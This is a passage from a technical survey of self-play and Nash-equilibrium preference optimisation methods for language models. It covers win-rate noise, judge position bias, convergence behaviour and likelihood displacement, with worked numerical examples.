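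Another drawback of tournaments in a preference game is that they choose each response's opponents, while the exact update uses the win rate against random responses from πₜ. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) compares each new response with the current best, worst and median, which keeps the number of comparisons proportional to K. It then fits a Bradley-Terry model to the results, because raw win rates would depend on which responses were compared. This correction works when a score explains the preferences, but when preferences are cyclic, the fitted scores again depend on which pairs were compared.

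### How noisy the estimates are

With n independent yes-or-no comparisons, the standard error of a win rate w is √(w(1 − w)/n). When w is near one half, four comparisons give a standard error of about 0.25, which is nearly as large as the true gap of 0.26 between A and B in the running example.

Suppose A and B each face four random opponents from the example's policy. A's estimated win rate is higher than B's 66% of the time, equal 21% of the time and lower 13% of the time. The standard error of the estimated gap is 0.34, and reducing it to 0.05 would take 186 comparisons for each response.

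A judge that returns probabilities gives much more precise estimates. The variance of a single yes-or-no result for A is 0.24, of which 0.04 comes from the choice of opponent and 0.20 from the randomness of the verdict. Probabilities remove the second part, so four comparisons give a standard error of 0.10 for A instead of 0.245, and 0.16 for the gap. Using the same four opponents for both responses lowers the error of the gap to 0.14, because an easy opponent raises both estimates. Asking the judge about the same pair repeatedly also reduces the variance from the verdict, but not the variance from the choice of opponents.

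A judge that always gives the same verdict on a pair defines a different game, even if it looks less noisy. If it always picks the response that most people prefer, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A with certainty. The win rates against the current policy change from 0.60, 0.34 and 0.49 to 0.55, 0.35 and 0.60, so the update now favours C most. The Nash policy also changes, from (2/7, 1/7, 4/7) to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Extra samples cannot recover the strength of each preference.

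SPPO's estimator also counts each response's comparison with itself, which is always a half. The average over all K comparisons is therefore

ŵ(y) − 1/2 = ((K − 1)/K) × (average result against the others − 1/2).

This shrinks every deviation from one half by a fifth when K = 5 and by half when K = 2. For A with five responses, the expected estimate falls from 0.60 to 0.58, but the standard error falls from 0.245 to 0.196, so the estimate is closer to the truth on average. In SPPO's loss, the shrinkage has the same effect as a smaller η, and multiplying the deviations by K/(K − 1) would undo it.

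### Which losses can use a noisy estimate

A squared loss tolerates noise well as long as the errors average zero, because it fits the mean of its targets. SPPO and REBEL both benefit from this, and IPO and INPO rely on it most, since they regress on a single binary label per pair. Zhang and colleagues suggest that avoiding win-rate estimates may also prevent harm from estimation errors. But a single label is noisier than an average of several comparisons, so the advantage of using one has to come from needing fewer comparisons or from avoiding bias.

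The soft label in DNO's theoretical loss is more sensitive to noise because it passes the estimated gap through a sigmoid, and the average sigmoid of a noisy number generally differs from the sigmoid of its mean. For A and B with four yes-or-no comparisons each, the bias is small before the win rates are scaled, with the average label corresponding to a gap of 0.253 instead of 0.26. The bias becomes severe when the factor c scales up the win rates to bring labels closer to 1. At c ≈ 11.3, which should give this pair a label of 0.95, the noise lowers the average label to 0.76, and the loss fits a gap of only 0.10.

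Estimating log Z is worse still. Z averages exp(η w(y)), and an exponential magnifies overestimates more than underestimates. If every response in the example has its own four yes-or-no comparisons, then even averaging over an unlimited number of responses gives the wrong answer:

| η | Exact log Z | SPPO's constant | Estimate from noisy win rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.506 | 0.5 | 0.536 |
| 10 | 5.47 | 5 | 7.73 |

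SPPO's constant is closer to the true value in both rows, although it uses no data. Averaging over too few responses biases the logarithm downwards, but the two errors may not cancel.

### Choosing the extremes and then believing them

Squared losses tolerate errors in estimated win rates only if those errors average zero, and selecting responses by their estimated win rates breaks that condition. If five responses are equally good and a judge picks the winner of each pair at random, the response with the most wins will have won 82% of its four comparisons on average, or 76% with the self-comparison included, although its true win rate is 50%. At SPPO's setting of η = 1,000, the 76% estimate would give a response no better than the others a target log-ratio of about 258.

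Wu and colleagues select the best and worst of five responses using the same comparisons that supply the win rates. PairRM returns probabilities, so their noise is smaller than in the coin-tossing case, but the choice of opponents still produces a bias. For example, if a judge has a strict ranking and no randomness, the best of five responses wins all four comparisons with the others, while its true win rate is 5/6 on average. Including the self-comparison reduces the error here by lowering the estimate from 1 to 0.9.

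This helps somewhat in interpreting the ablation in which SPPO did about as well with K = 2 as with K = 5. The K = 2 version still picked the best and worst of five responses, but compared each only with the other and with itself. Under a strict ranking, it estimates the winner's win rate as 0.75, which is too low by about as much as the K = 5 estimate of 0.9 is too high. The ablation therefore changed the bias and the effective step size as well as the noise, so its result is weak evidence that noise is harmless. Fresh comparisons for the selected responses would remove the selection bias but require more calls.

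### Judges that change their minds

The game requires P(y ≻ y′) + P(y′ ≻ y) = 1. A language model judge may break this rule because its verdict can depend on which response it reads first. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) showed three models 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. The two verdicts were inconsistent for 25.3% of pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% with Qwen3-4B and 76.2% with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tested eight judges on responses containing advertising and found that they were inconsistent 31.4% of the time on average, and the most stable judge 24.4% of the time.

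Judges differ in which position they favour and how strongly they favour it. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested judges on summaries and found that Claude Haiku 4.5's choice depended on the order in 908 comparisons. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in one. GPT-4o-mini had 329 such comparisons and also strongly favoured the second summary, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 and only a mild preference.

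Asking a judge in both orders and averaging the answers ensures that two responses' win rates against each other sum to one, but it takes twice as many calls. Choosing the order at random gives the same result on average with one call. If a judge answers by position alone in a share q of comparisons, randomising the order multiplies every win rate's distance from one half by 1 − q. At q = 0.31, the gap between A and B would fall from 0.26 to 0.18, which again amounts to a smaller step. Self-play already provides part of this protection, since independent samples arrive in an arbitrary order. For the same reason, INPO's rule that the first response wins a tie is no worse than breaking ties at random.

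A teacher's response does not have that protection. In the re-implementation of DNO by Tsai and colleagues, the annotator always read GPT-4o's response last, so any position bias affected it systematically. They did not measure the size or direction of the bias.

This inconsistency also matters for the case for preference games. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) compared six small judges and found position bias mostly on pairs of similar quality. Judges whose verdicts depended more on order also produced more cycles among triples of texts, with a correlation of 0.93, and the paper concludes that the cycles largely reflect the same indecision. A cycle in a judge's verdicts may therefore be a series of near-ties broken by position. Treating these verdicts as strong preferences would give the game a cycle that averaging over orders might remove. The paper also found that overall measures of bias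 poorly predicted the quality of a judge's ranking, so a low failure rate is not enough to identify a good judge.

More data does not fix these errors. In *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) fit one statistical model to pairwise verdicts and ratings together, with terms for biases such as position, length and a judge's severity. They report reliable rankings from substantially fewer comparisons, but a ranking cannot represent a genuine cycle in preferences.

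### Scores in place of comparisons

DNO's single scoring call uses the least compute to rank a whole set of responses, but a rubric score is not a win rate. Scores also tend to cluster. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) cites a study of paper reviewing in which most ratings were 6 or 7. In Tsai and colleagues' runs with different sample counts, the winning responses averaged 5.8 to 5.9 out of 6, which leaves little room to separate a good response from an excellent one. A judge can also decisively prefer one of two responses whose average scores are practically equal, a mismatch that *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) calls the pairwise–pointwise gap.

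The *Comparative Evaluation* paper also examined why comparisons agreed better with human scores than ratings did. The advantage came from where the ratings fell on the scale rather than from their order. DNO relies on the order of ratings for its labels and on the distance between them for its margin filter.

Scoring responses side by side can make the scale drift. GPT-4o's own responses averaged 4.86 in the first round of the Llama run and 4.26 in the third, although the teacher had not changed. The new prompts in each round may have been harder, or GPT-4o may have given its own responses lower scores because the responses beside them had improved. Tsai and colleagues could not tell which. They discarded annotator replies that had too few scores or inconsistent numbering, so the affected prompts produced no training pairs.

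### Preference models that score with vectors

A reward model reads each response once and gives it a number, which is cheap but cannot express a cycle. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) keeps the single reading and replaces the number with a vector. In two dimensions, the score of y against y′ is

s(y, y′) = |v||v′| sin(angle from v′ to v),

and σ(s) gives the preference probability. Swapping the responses reverses the angle and the sign of the score, so the two probabilities always sum to one. Larger models use several such planes and add up the scores. The paper proves that with enough planes, the vectors can reproduce any table of scores with this symmetry, including cyclic ones.

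The A, B, C example needs only one plane. Three vectors spaced 120 degrees apart, with lengths 1.10 (A), 2.30 (B) and 0.42 (C), reproduce the probabilities 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. A beats B by a wide margin because both vectors are fairly long, and the two comparisons with C are closer because its vector is short.

For eight responses, the model processes each text once, and simple arithmetic on the resulting vectors gives all 28 preferences. Adding a ninth response requires processing one more text instead of making eight more comparisons, so a larger K becomes practical. The model also cannot have a position bias, because it processes each response separately. However, it cannot check one response directly against another, and any error in a response's vector affects every comparison that involves that response. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses these models for reinforcement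 learning and describes an earlier method that combined them with an SPPO-style loss.

### When a small error changes the equilibrium

In the example, C beats A 60% of the time and makes up 57% of the Nash policy. If the estimated win rate of C against A is 49%, A appears to beat both of the others, and the Nash policy changes to always answering A. With 25 yes-or-no comparisons of C and A, the estimate falls below 50% about 15% of the time.

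Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, call this a fragile consensus. They train for the worst case by letting the opponent choose both its policy and a table of preferences, which must stay within a total KL divergence ρ of the estimated one. Narrow preferences are easy to reverse. In the example, reversing C's win over A takes a ρ of just over 0.02, compared with 0.51 for A's win over B. The exact problem is computationally hard, so they solve an approximation that gives a lower bound on the worst-case value. On a summarisation task, outside judges preferred their policy to Nash-MD's in five of six configurations.

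The KL penalty of the regularised game by itself offers some protection against estimation error. In *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) study preferences built from vectors, much like those above. They solve the game exactly for the estimated preferences and bound how far the best opponent could exceed a fair result under the true ones. The bound is proportional to the estimation error without a penalty and to the square of the error with one, so with a penalty, halving a small error cuts the bound to a quarter. The constant in the squared bound grows as the penalty weakens, so a run with a very small τ benefits little.

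## From one good step to an equilibrium

REBEL, SPPO, DNO and INPO are all designed to make each update accurate. But even a long run of exact updates may not end at an equilibrium. Suppose a model could carry out the exact multiplicative-weights update in the A, B, C example, starting from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) with η = 4. The table shows the current policy and the average of all policies so far. The gaps are duality gaps without any penalty, so they are zero only at the Nash policy, about (0.29, 0.14, 0.57).

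| Round | Current policy | Its gap | Average policy | Its gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (0.75, 0.05, 0.19) | 0.13 | (0.64, 0.17, 0.19) | 0.09 |
| 15 | (0.03, 0.02, 0.95) | 0.36 | (0.37, 0.04, 0.60) | 0.06 |
| 23 | (0.10, 0.79, 0.10) | 0.62 | (0.25, 0.16, 0.59) | 0.03 |
| 28 | (0.96, 0.00, 0.04) | 0.19 | (0.34, 0.17, 0.49) | 0.03 |

A rises to 75%, then falls as C, which beats it, rises. B falls below 0.1% in round 7 but climbs to 79% by round 23, because it beats C. A then rises again and peaks at 96%. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes the last policy of such a run as cycling around the equilibrium. That is accurate for very small steps, but larger steps also push the policy away from the equilibrium. In this run, its KL distance from the Nash policy grows from 0.33 to 1.70 in 28 rounds.

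The average does much better for a simple reason. In each round, the log of A's probability relative to C's changes by η times the difference between their win rates. Over T rounds, the total change is ηT times the difference between their win rates *against the average policy*. If the total change is small compared with ηT, A and C must win about equally often against the average, as they do against the Nash policy. (With a fixed η the guarantee stops improving at a gap proportional to η, so SPPO's theorem uses smaller steps for longer runs.)

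Deploying the average means saving every policy and picking one at random for each prompt. Wang and colleagues object to having to store and run them all, and 28 copies of a model with seven billion 16-bit weights take up almost 400 gigabytes. Averaging the weights into a single model would give a different policy, because a network's probabilities are not linear in its weights. In a short run, the average would also be a poor model to deploy, since after three rounds a third of its responses would come from the first and least trained policy. Papers therefore usually deploy the last checkpoint or, as Rosset and colleagues recommend, the one that does best on validation data, although neither has the average's guarantee.

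### A fixed anchor

The usual way to make the last policy converge is to add a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy, as INPO does. This requires one more frozen model to score each response, and the training target becomes the equilibrium of the regularised game.

The penalty strength τ affects both how fast the method converges and which equilibrium it reaches. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* proves that its two-step version of mirror descent converges at a rate that depends on how cyclic the preferences are. Let s be the largest error that remains when the best possible set of scores is used to explain the preference margins. In the example, s = 0.7/3 ≈ 0.23. With the best step size the theorem allows, the KL distance to the regularised equilibrium shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + (τ/s)² per round. The table uses (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) as the reference.

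| τ | Regularised equilibrium | Its gap without the penalty | Rounds that guarantee half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.55, 0.25, 0.20) | 0.16 | 1 |
| 0.05 | (0.45, 0.07, 0.48) | 0.06 | 16 |
| 0.01 | (0.31, 0.12, 0.57) | 0.01 | 378 |

A strong penalty makes training converge quickly, but to a policy that rivals can easily exploit, while a weak one brings the policy close to the Nash policy only after hundreds of rounds. According to the paper, earlier guarantees of this kind can be much more pessimistic because they depend on the strength of all preferences, including the part that a score can explain.

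Whether it is a fault that the penalty shifts the equilibrium depends on the purpose of the reference policy. Wang and colleagues say the regularised equilibrium fails to reflect true human preferences. Munos and colleagues wanted the penalty partly because a learned preference model may be wrong far from its training data, in which case the unregularised equilibrium may reflect the preference model's mistakes.

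### Moving the anchor

Magnetic Preference Optimization (MPO) is designed to converge quickly without the shift in equilibrium that regularisation causes. It solves the regularised game repeatedly, using each solution as the reference policy for the next round. Wang and colleagues prove that each change of reference reduces the KL distance to the nearest Nash policy and that the sequence converges to a Nash policy.

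In the example with τ = 0.05, four successive moves give the solutions (0.45, 0.07, 0.48), (0.29, 0.09, 0.62), (0.26, 0.14, 0.61) and (0.27, 0.15, 0.57). The distance from the Nash policy falls from 0.33 at the start to 0.069, 0.014 and 0.003 after the first, second and third moves.

Within one regularised game, the distance shrinks by a factor of 1 + ητ per round, provided η is at most τ/L², where L measures how sharply the payoffs respond to a change in policy. A small τ weakens the pull and also forces smaller steps, so the number of rounds grows in proportion to 1/τ². It is hard to tell when a language model has solved one of these games, so Wang and colleagues move the reference after a preset number of iterations.

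Their implementation makes a more serious change. It uses a policy gradient instead of a regression, with one KL penalty towards the reference and another towards the latest policy. To save memory, it also uses the reference as the opponent and replaces both at the same time. Between replacements, the model therefore learns to beat a frozen copy of itself while being penalised for moving away from that copy. The exact solution is the multiplicative-weights update with η = 1/τ. At τ = 0.25, fully optimised stages would reproduce the widening cycle in the first table. The convergence proof relies on an opponent that changes during the stage.

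The experiments still show large gains. Wang and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model for safety, and GPT-4o preferred its responses to the starting model's in 51.8%, 69.9% and 79.5% of comparisons after one, two and three rounds. A model trained on the same prompts without self-play won 30.1% of comparisons and tied 54.2%. Keeping the reference fixed also gave worse results, which Wang and colleagues read as confirmation that a fixed reference leads only to the regularised equilibrium. A simpler explanation is that updating the reference lets the model move further from its starting point, which helps when the starting model is unsafe. On six general benchmarks, four rounds raised the average score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 33.2 to 34.0.

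### Reacting to the next opponent

Multiplicative weights overshoots because it responds to the policy it is about to leave. A proximal-point step uses win rates against the *new* policy:

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y) exp(η P(y ≻ πₜ₊₁)).

The new policy appears on both sides of the equation, so it can't be computed directly. Solving the equation is equivalent to solving a regularised game with πₜ as the reference and τ = 1/η, so each reference update in MPO's theory is a proximal-point step. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* is named after the same idea. Two other methods need less computation because they use an estimate of the next opponent instead of solving for it.

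An extragradient method makes a trial update, measures win rates against the trial policy, then returns to the starting point and updates again using those win rates. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, apply this to the regularised game, with both updates taking the same form as INPO's. For exact updates, the KL distance to the regularised equilibrium after T rounds is at most (1 − ητ)^T times the initial distance. To approach the Nash policy of the original game instead, they start from a uniform policy, use it as the reference and set τ in proportion to the gap they will accept.

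EGPO's loss resembles online IPO's. It compares two responses, y and y′, with a common opponent y″ and fits

( log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − log(π(y′)/π_ref(y′)) − [I(y, y″) − I(y′, y″)]/τ )²,

where I is 1 if the first response wins and 0 otherwise. The opponent comes from the current policy for the trial update and from the trial policy for the real one. If y and y′ are drawn uniformly from all possible responses and the policy is an explicit table of probabilities, then one gradient step on the average loss, with the right learning rate, *is* the exact update. There is no inner loss to minimise, so no error from stopping early.

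That equivalence does not hold for language models. Almost every uniformly drawn text would be gibberish, so Zhou and colleagues sample from the current policy at a high temperature. A gradient step on a network's weights also changes many responses at once. Each round requires two updates, each with new comparisons.

The convergence rate also depends on N, the number of possible responses. The theorem requires η to be at most 1/(τ + 2N + 1), and the stated figure of about 1/ε rounds to reach a gap of ε in the original game leaves out a factor of 1/η, which is at least 2N. That factor matters little with three responses, but with 10⁴⁵⁰ it makes the guarantee of no practical use.

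In simulations on small games, EGPO converged at the predicted rate, and its lead was largest at τ = 0.01. With stronger penalties, ordinary mirror descent on the regularised game did about as well. Zhou and colleagues then trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, with another fine-tuned Gemma as the judge in both training and evaluation. EGPO's two best checkpoints beat the reference in about 77% of comparisons, against 73% for Nash-MD and 72% for the better MPO checkpoint. In direct comparisons with MPO, they won only 50.6% to 53.1% of the time.

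Zhou and colleagues see non-transitive preferences in one of these results. MPO did worse than Nash-MD against the reference but beat Nash-MD directly. The three models still have a consistent order, with MPO first, Nash-MD second and the reference last, so the preferences do not form a cycle.

### Optimistic updates without a penalty

Optimistic methods predict the next opponent by extrapolating from the last two rounds. The optimistic multiplicative-weights update is

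πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y) exp(η [2wₜ(y) − wₜ₋₁(y)]),

where wₜ and wₜ₋₁ are win rates against the current and previous policies. If a response's win rate is falling, the update expects it to keep falling. In the example, again with η = 4 and with an ordinary first step, the policy after 28 rounds is (0.31, 0.16, 0.53). Its gap is 0.02, a tenth of the gap that plain multiplicative weights leaves.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, prove that the last policy converges to a Nash policy without regularisation. After an initial period of oscillation, the distance shrinks by at least a constant factor per round, so the number of further rounds needed to reach a target gap of δ grows only with log(1/δ). The theorem requires ηL < 1/2, where L here is the largest preference margin. In the example L is 0.4, so the theorem covers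 η < 1.25, and the run with η = 4 converged outside that range.

The theorem also assumes that some Nash policy gives every response a positive probability. A Nash policy gives zero probability to any response that loses to it more than half the time, so under this assumption every possible response must win exactly half its comparisons with that policy. This holds for A, B and C, but it fails if we add a fourth response that loses to all three, and a language model can produce many such responses. The update may still converge in these cases, but the proof doesn't cover them.

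Even when the assumption holds, the constants depend on the smallest probability p in the Nash policy, which is at most 10⁻⁴⁵⁰ when there are 10⁴⁵⁰ responses. The convergence rate is proportional to p³, and the bound on the initial period contains 1/p⁶. Chen and colleagues consider this a large improvement on an earlier result, which had constants exponential in 1/p and required a unique equilibrium. They also think their bounds are loose.

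A trainable version can use EGPO's loss with the current policy in place of the fixed reference. It needs only one new opponent policy per round, but the previous one must remain available because wₜ₋₁ compares new responses with that policy's responses. Published runs often use new prompts in every round, so the previous policy would have to generate responses to them. Chen and colleagues did not have the resources to train a language model this way. They tested the update on artificial games with 10 and 100 responses, where it outperformed the other methods.

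Some optimistic guarantees apply only to averages. Chen and colleagues list ONPO, an earlier optimistic method for language models, as needing about 1/δ rounds, compared with 1/δ² for SPPO. In *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, Ha (2026) proves that with a small constant step, each player's total regret stays bounded however long the game lasts. Regret is how much better the player would have done with the best fixed choice. The average play therefore approaches equilibrium at a rate of 1/T, even with many players and payoffs that don't sum to a constant. The bound depends on the number of responses, but the proof doesn't establish how, and the result doesn't cover the last policy.

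### Penalties other than the usual KL

Nash-MD and INPO work by blending log-probabilities, which only suits the penalty KL(π‖π_ref). RSPO, the extension of SPPO by Tang and colleagues, allows others by adding the penalty directly to the loss:

( log(π(y)/πₜ(y)) − η [w(y) − 1/2] )² + λR(π, π_ref).

R can be any suitable measure of distance from the reference model, and λ sets its weight. Adapting an existing SPPO implementation requires only the extra term, the reference model's probabilities and some tuning of λ.

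Tang and colleagues prove that the last policy converges to the equilibrium of the game with penalty R if R curves at least as strongly as the KL divergence and the step is small enough. The usual KL penalty curves strongly enough. The reversed form, KL(π_ref‖π), does so only when multiplied by a huge constant, because it barely changes when the policy moves probability between responses that the reference almost never gives. The proof also assumes that the responses come from the policy being trained, which is true only at the start of each SPPO round.

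With tuned penalties, RSPO raised SPPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 28.5% to 35.4% for Mistral-7B, from 38.8% to 43.7% for Llama-3-8B and from 50.5% to 51.8% for a Gemma model. The Gemma gain is smaller than the sampling error. Mistral did best when the penalty combined both directions of the KL divergence. On Mistral and Llama, the usual direction raised the raw win rate, while the reversed direction made responses shorter. The choice of penalty therefore seems to affect what the model writes as well as how stable training is.

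### Errors that carry over

All of these methods start each round from the policy that the last round actually produced, so an imperfect fit affects later rounds. Suppose every fit adds the same error e(y) to the log-probability of a response. Without a fixed reference, the errors add up, and after ten rounds the total is 10e(y). With one, each round keeps only a fraction 1 − ητ of the old error, so the total never exceeds e(y)/(ητ), or three times the error of one round at INPO's setting of ητ = 1/3. (This ignores the effect of the errors on later win rates.)

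An error that recurs in every round also changes which equilibrium training moves towards. It has the same effect as adding a bonus of e(y)/η to the response's win rate, which makes the game slightly different. At η = 4, an error of 0.08 in favour of A has the effect of adding two percentage points to A's win rate. This moves the unregularised equilibrium from (0.286, 0.143, 0.571) to (0.286, 0.114, 0.600). A's share stays the same, while B, which A beats, loses share to C. Smaller steps make the shift larger, because the same fitting error then corresponds to a larger bonus.

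Most of the convergence proofs, including those for SPPO, INPO and the optimistic method, assume exact updates. REBEL's theorem allows a limited squared error in every round, but in the preference game it covers only the average policy. DNO's theorem bounds the error of a single round. Wang and colleagues extend their analysis to regularised games that are solved only approximately.

EGPO's theorem covers the last policy and allows noisy win rates, as long as the errors average zero and are independent across responses. The noise doesn't change the convergence rate, but it adds a floor of 4σ² log(3N)/τ to the bound on the KL distance, where σ measures the noise and N is the number of possible responses. If N is 10⁴⁵⁰, σ must be below about 0.011 for this floor to be lower than the largest possible starting distance, 1/(2τ). That would take around 2,000 yes-or-no comparisons per response.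 The theorem does not cover a network that misfits the same kinds of response in every round.

The squared-error bound of Lee and colleagues holds for any strongly convex penalty, not just KL, when the errors are in the judge's preferences rather than in the fit.

Chen and colleagues' simulations suggest how much incomplete fitting can matter. SPPO, MPO and ONPO each minimise a new loss in every round. With ten gradient steps per round, none converged, even after an extensive search over settings, and they took three to ten times as long to run as the methods that take single gradient steps. Language-model training takes many more steps per round, but it also has far more to fit.

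### What three to six rounds can show

SPPO, INPO and the smaller DNO run used three rounds, MPO three or four, and the larger DNO run six. It is hard to tell from so few rounds whether a method converges. In the example with η = 4, plain multiplicative weights and the optimistic update both start with a gap of 0.20. Over the first three rounds, the gaps are 0.08, 0.13 and 0.14 for plain multiplicative weights and 0.08, 0.12 and 0.11 for the optimistic update, so both appear to have made progress. The tenfold difference between them appears only after 28 rounds.

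Short runs can be enough when preferences are nearly transitive. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* studies repeated best replies with a fixed reference when s, the part of the preferences that no score explains, is small compared with τ. The first round gives the same policy as ordinary RLHF with each response's average win rate against the reference as its reward. The second adds the main correction for cycles, and later rounds change little. At τ = 1, the second round comes within 0.001 of every equilibrium probability even with the example's strong cycle. But at INPO's τ of about 0.0017, s would have to be well below 0.2 percentage points to meet the paper's condition.

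Benchmarks cannot show whether a model has reached equilibrium either, because they usually measure win rates against a fixed opponent. In the example, the Nash policy wins exactly half its comparisons with the starting policy. Over the first 28 rounds of multiplicative weights, the win rate against the starting policy is highest in round 28, at 59.5%. By then the model answers A 96% of the time, and a rival that always answers C would beat it almost 60% of the time. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest win rate would therefore favour a policy far from equilibrium. A more direct test would be to freeze the final model and train a new opponent to beat it. If the opponent wins 60% of its comparisons, the duality gap of the unregularised game is at least 0.20.

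## What finite data leaves undetermined

The pairwise equation behind REBEL and INPO has a single solution only if it holds for every pair of possible responses, and a training batch contains very few of those pairs. Eight sampled responses determine at most seven independent differences between log-ratios, and using only the best and worst of the eight determines one. The policy must divide its probability among some 10⁴⁵⁰ texts. As *Synthetic Cultural Agents from Aggregate Anchors* (2026) notes about DPO, a finite set of comparisons constrains only the margins between the responses it includes. The probabilities of all other responses depend on the model's weights and the optimiser.

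### When both responses become less likely

Suppose a batch in the A, B, C example contains only A–B pairs. With η = 1, any policy that makes A 2.16 times as likely as B fits them perfectly. The policy (0.547, 0.253, 0.200) raises A and lowers B. But (0.342, 0.158, 0.500) fits equally well, even though it makes both A and B less likely and more than doubles the probability of C, which nobody rated.

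*C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem as one constraint on two unknown probabilities. In its example, the winning response starts at 0.02 and the losing response at 0.01, and the loss is lowest when the winner is 20 times as likely as the loser. Training could raise both probabilities, to 0.4 and 0.02, or lower both, to 0.001 and 0.00005. (The paper prints 0.0002 for the last figure, which gives a ratio of 5.) The two probabilities can't add up to more than one, but they can fall as far as zero.

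This doesn't explain why training would pick the bad solution. If every response had its own weight, a small gradient step on one pair would always raise the winner's probability. But language models share weights between responses, and a toy model shows the effect. Suppose the only answers are "Never", "No" and "Yes", and training can change only one number, h. Raising h by 1 multiplies their scores by e⁻², e⁻¹ and e² before normalisation. If the judge prefers "No" to "Never", raising h lowers the loss, because it increases the ratio of the probability of "No" to that of "Never".

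| | Never | No | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| After raising h by 1 | 4% | 22% | 74% |

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, observed the same thing in real models. They call it likelihood displacement, where the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls even as the loss falls. Several groups, including Pal and colleagues, had already reported the pattern in 2024. Razin and colleagues studied the simplest case by training each model with DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but most of the gain went to other spellings of "yes", which is harmless.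 They found similar results with IPO, and their analysis also covers REBEL's loss.

Their explanation generalizes the toy model. Training moves the model's internal state along the difference between the vectors for the two tokens, and any other token whose vector points the same way gains probability. For longer responses, displacement is worse when the model represents the winner and loser similarly. Displacement can undo safety training. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer some refusals of unsafe requests to others, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% because probability moved to answers that complied. Removing the pairs whose winner and loser were represented most similarly prevented this more effectively than Pal and colleagues' remedy of adding a supervised term that raises the winner's probability.

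*DPO-Shift* (2025) found displacement on test prompts as well as training prompts, and *Rethinking DPO* (2025) reports a shift towards responses unlike those in the training data. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one gradient step on one pair raised the winner's probability and lowered the loser's, but it also raised the probability of responses similar in meaning. The paper suggests that this side effect may lead to displacement. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) points out that DPO's gradient fades when the gap is large enough, however small the two probabilities are. DPO then does little to restore the winner's probability if it has fallen. The gradient of a squared pairwise loss also vanishes, at its target gap.

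### How much an anchor helps

SPPO's per-response loss rules out such solutions in principle, because it gives the winner and loser separate targets. Asadi and colleagues propose a similar remedy, which penalises changes in the sum of the two log-probabilities. If the penalty is squared, it is the same anchor term that separates SPPO's loss from IPO's. In their example, the penalty leaves one solution, in which the winner's probability rises to 0.063 and the loser's falls to 0.0032. They report that their method gives better MT-Bench results than DPO with models of up to 13 billion parameters.

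Noise Contrastive Alignment (NCA), which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents as a fix for the same problem, sets a finite target only for the winner's implicit reward. Its loss is lowest when that reward is log 2, while the loser's implicit reward can fall without limit.

An anchor changes where the loss is lowest, but a model with shared weights may be unable to reach that point. In the toy model with β = 1, IPO's loss on the single pair raises h by 1 and leaves "No" at 22%. SPPO's loss raises h by only about 0.28. This leaves "No" at 57%, still below its starting value, while "Yes" more than doubles to 22%. The anchor prevents most of the displacement here, but it would prevent much less at the β of 0.001 that Wu and colleagues used.

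Sampling again in the next round offers another correction. If "Yes" now makes up 74% of the model's answers, it will dominate the next batch, and the judge can mark it down. Training on a fixed dataset doesn't allow this correction. But fresh samples don't prevent displacement within a round, and they can correct only a response that has become *too* likely.

### Strong responses that nobody samples

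A good response that the model almost never writes will almost never be judged. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes online preference optimisation as mostly reshaping what a model already does, because the training data remain limited to what the model produces.

Nan and colleagues make this precise for INPO with a case of one prompt and three responses. The strong response always beats the common one, the common one always beats the weak one, and the strong and weak responses are evenly matched. The reference policy gives the strong and weak responses probability e^(−1/(4τ)) each, where τ is the penalty strength (β in their paper). At τ = 0.02, that probability is about four in a million, yet by direct calculation the regularised equilibrium gives the strong response 79%.

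INPO starts from the reference policy, so nearly every pair consists of two copies of the common response. Such a pair has the same loss under every policy, so the model learns nothing from it. On average, it takes about 134,000 samples for one of the two rare responses to appear, and 36 billion at τ = 0.01. In general, if INPO draws n pairs in each of T + 1 rounds and 4n(T + 1) ≤ δe^(1/(4τ)), it stays at the reference policy throughout with probability at least 1 − δ.

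The result is exponential because the case is built with a reference that makes the strong response rarer as τ falls. It does not show that lowering τ exponentially slows the training of a given model. With a fixed reference, the expected wait for the first strong response is at most one over its starting probability, whatever τ is. The proof also assumes a finite set of policies that contains the reference, the equilibrium and the exact updates that training needs, with no other prompts or similar responses from which the model could generalise. In a real network, the spillover that causes displacement could also make a good unseen response more likely.

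The proof treats the remaining duality gap as a constant, but its lower bound on that gap, 2τ KL(π_ref‖π*), depends on τ. The conclusion still holds if every rival is allowed. A rival that always gives the strong response wins almost every time and incurs a penalty of 1/4, so the gap is about 0.5 for any small τ.

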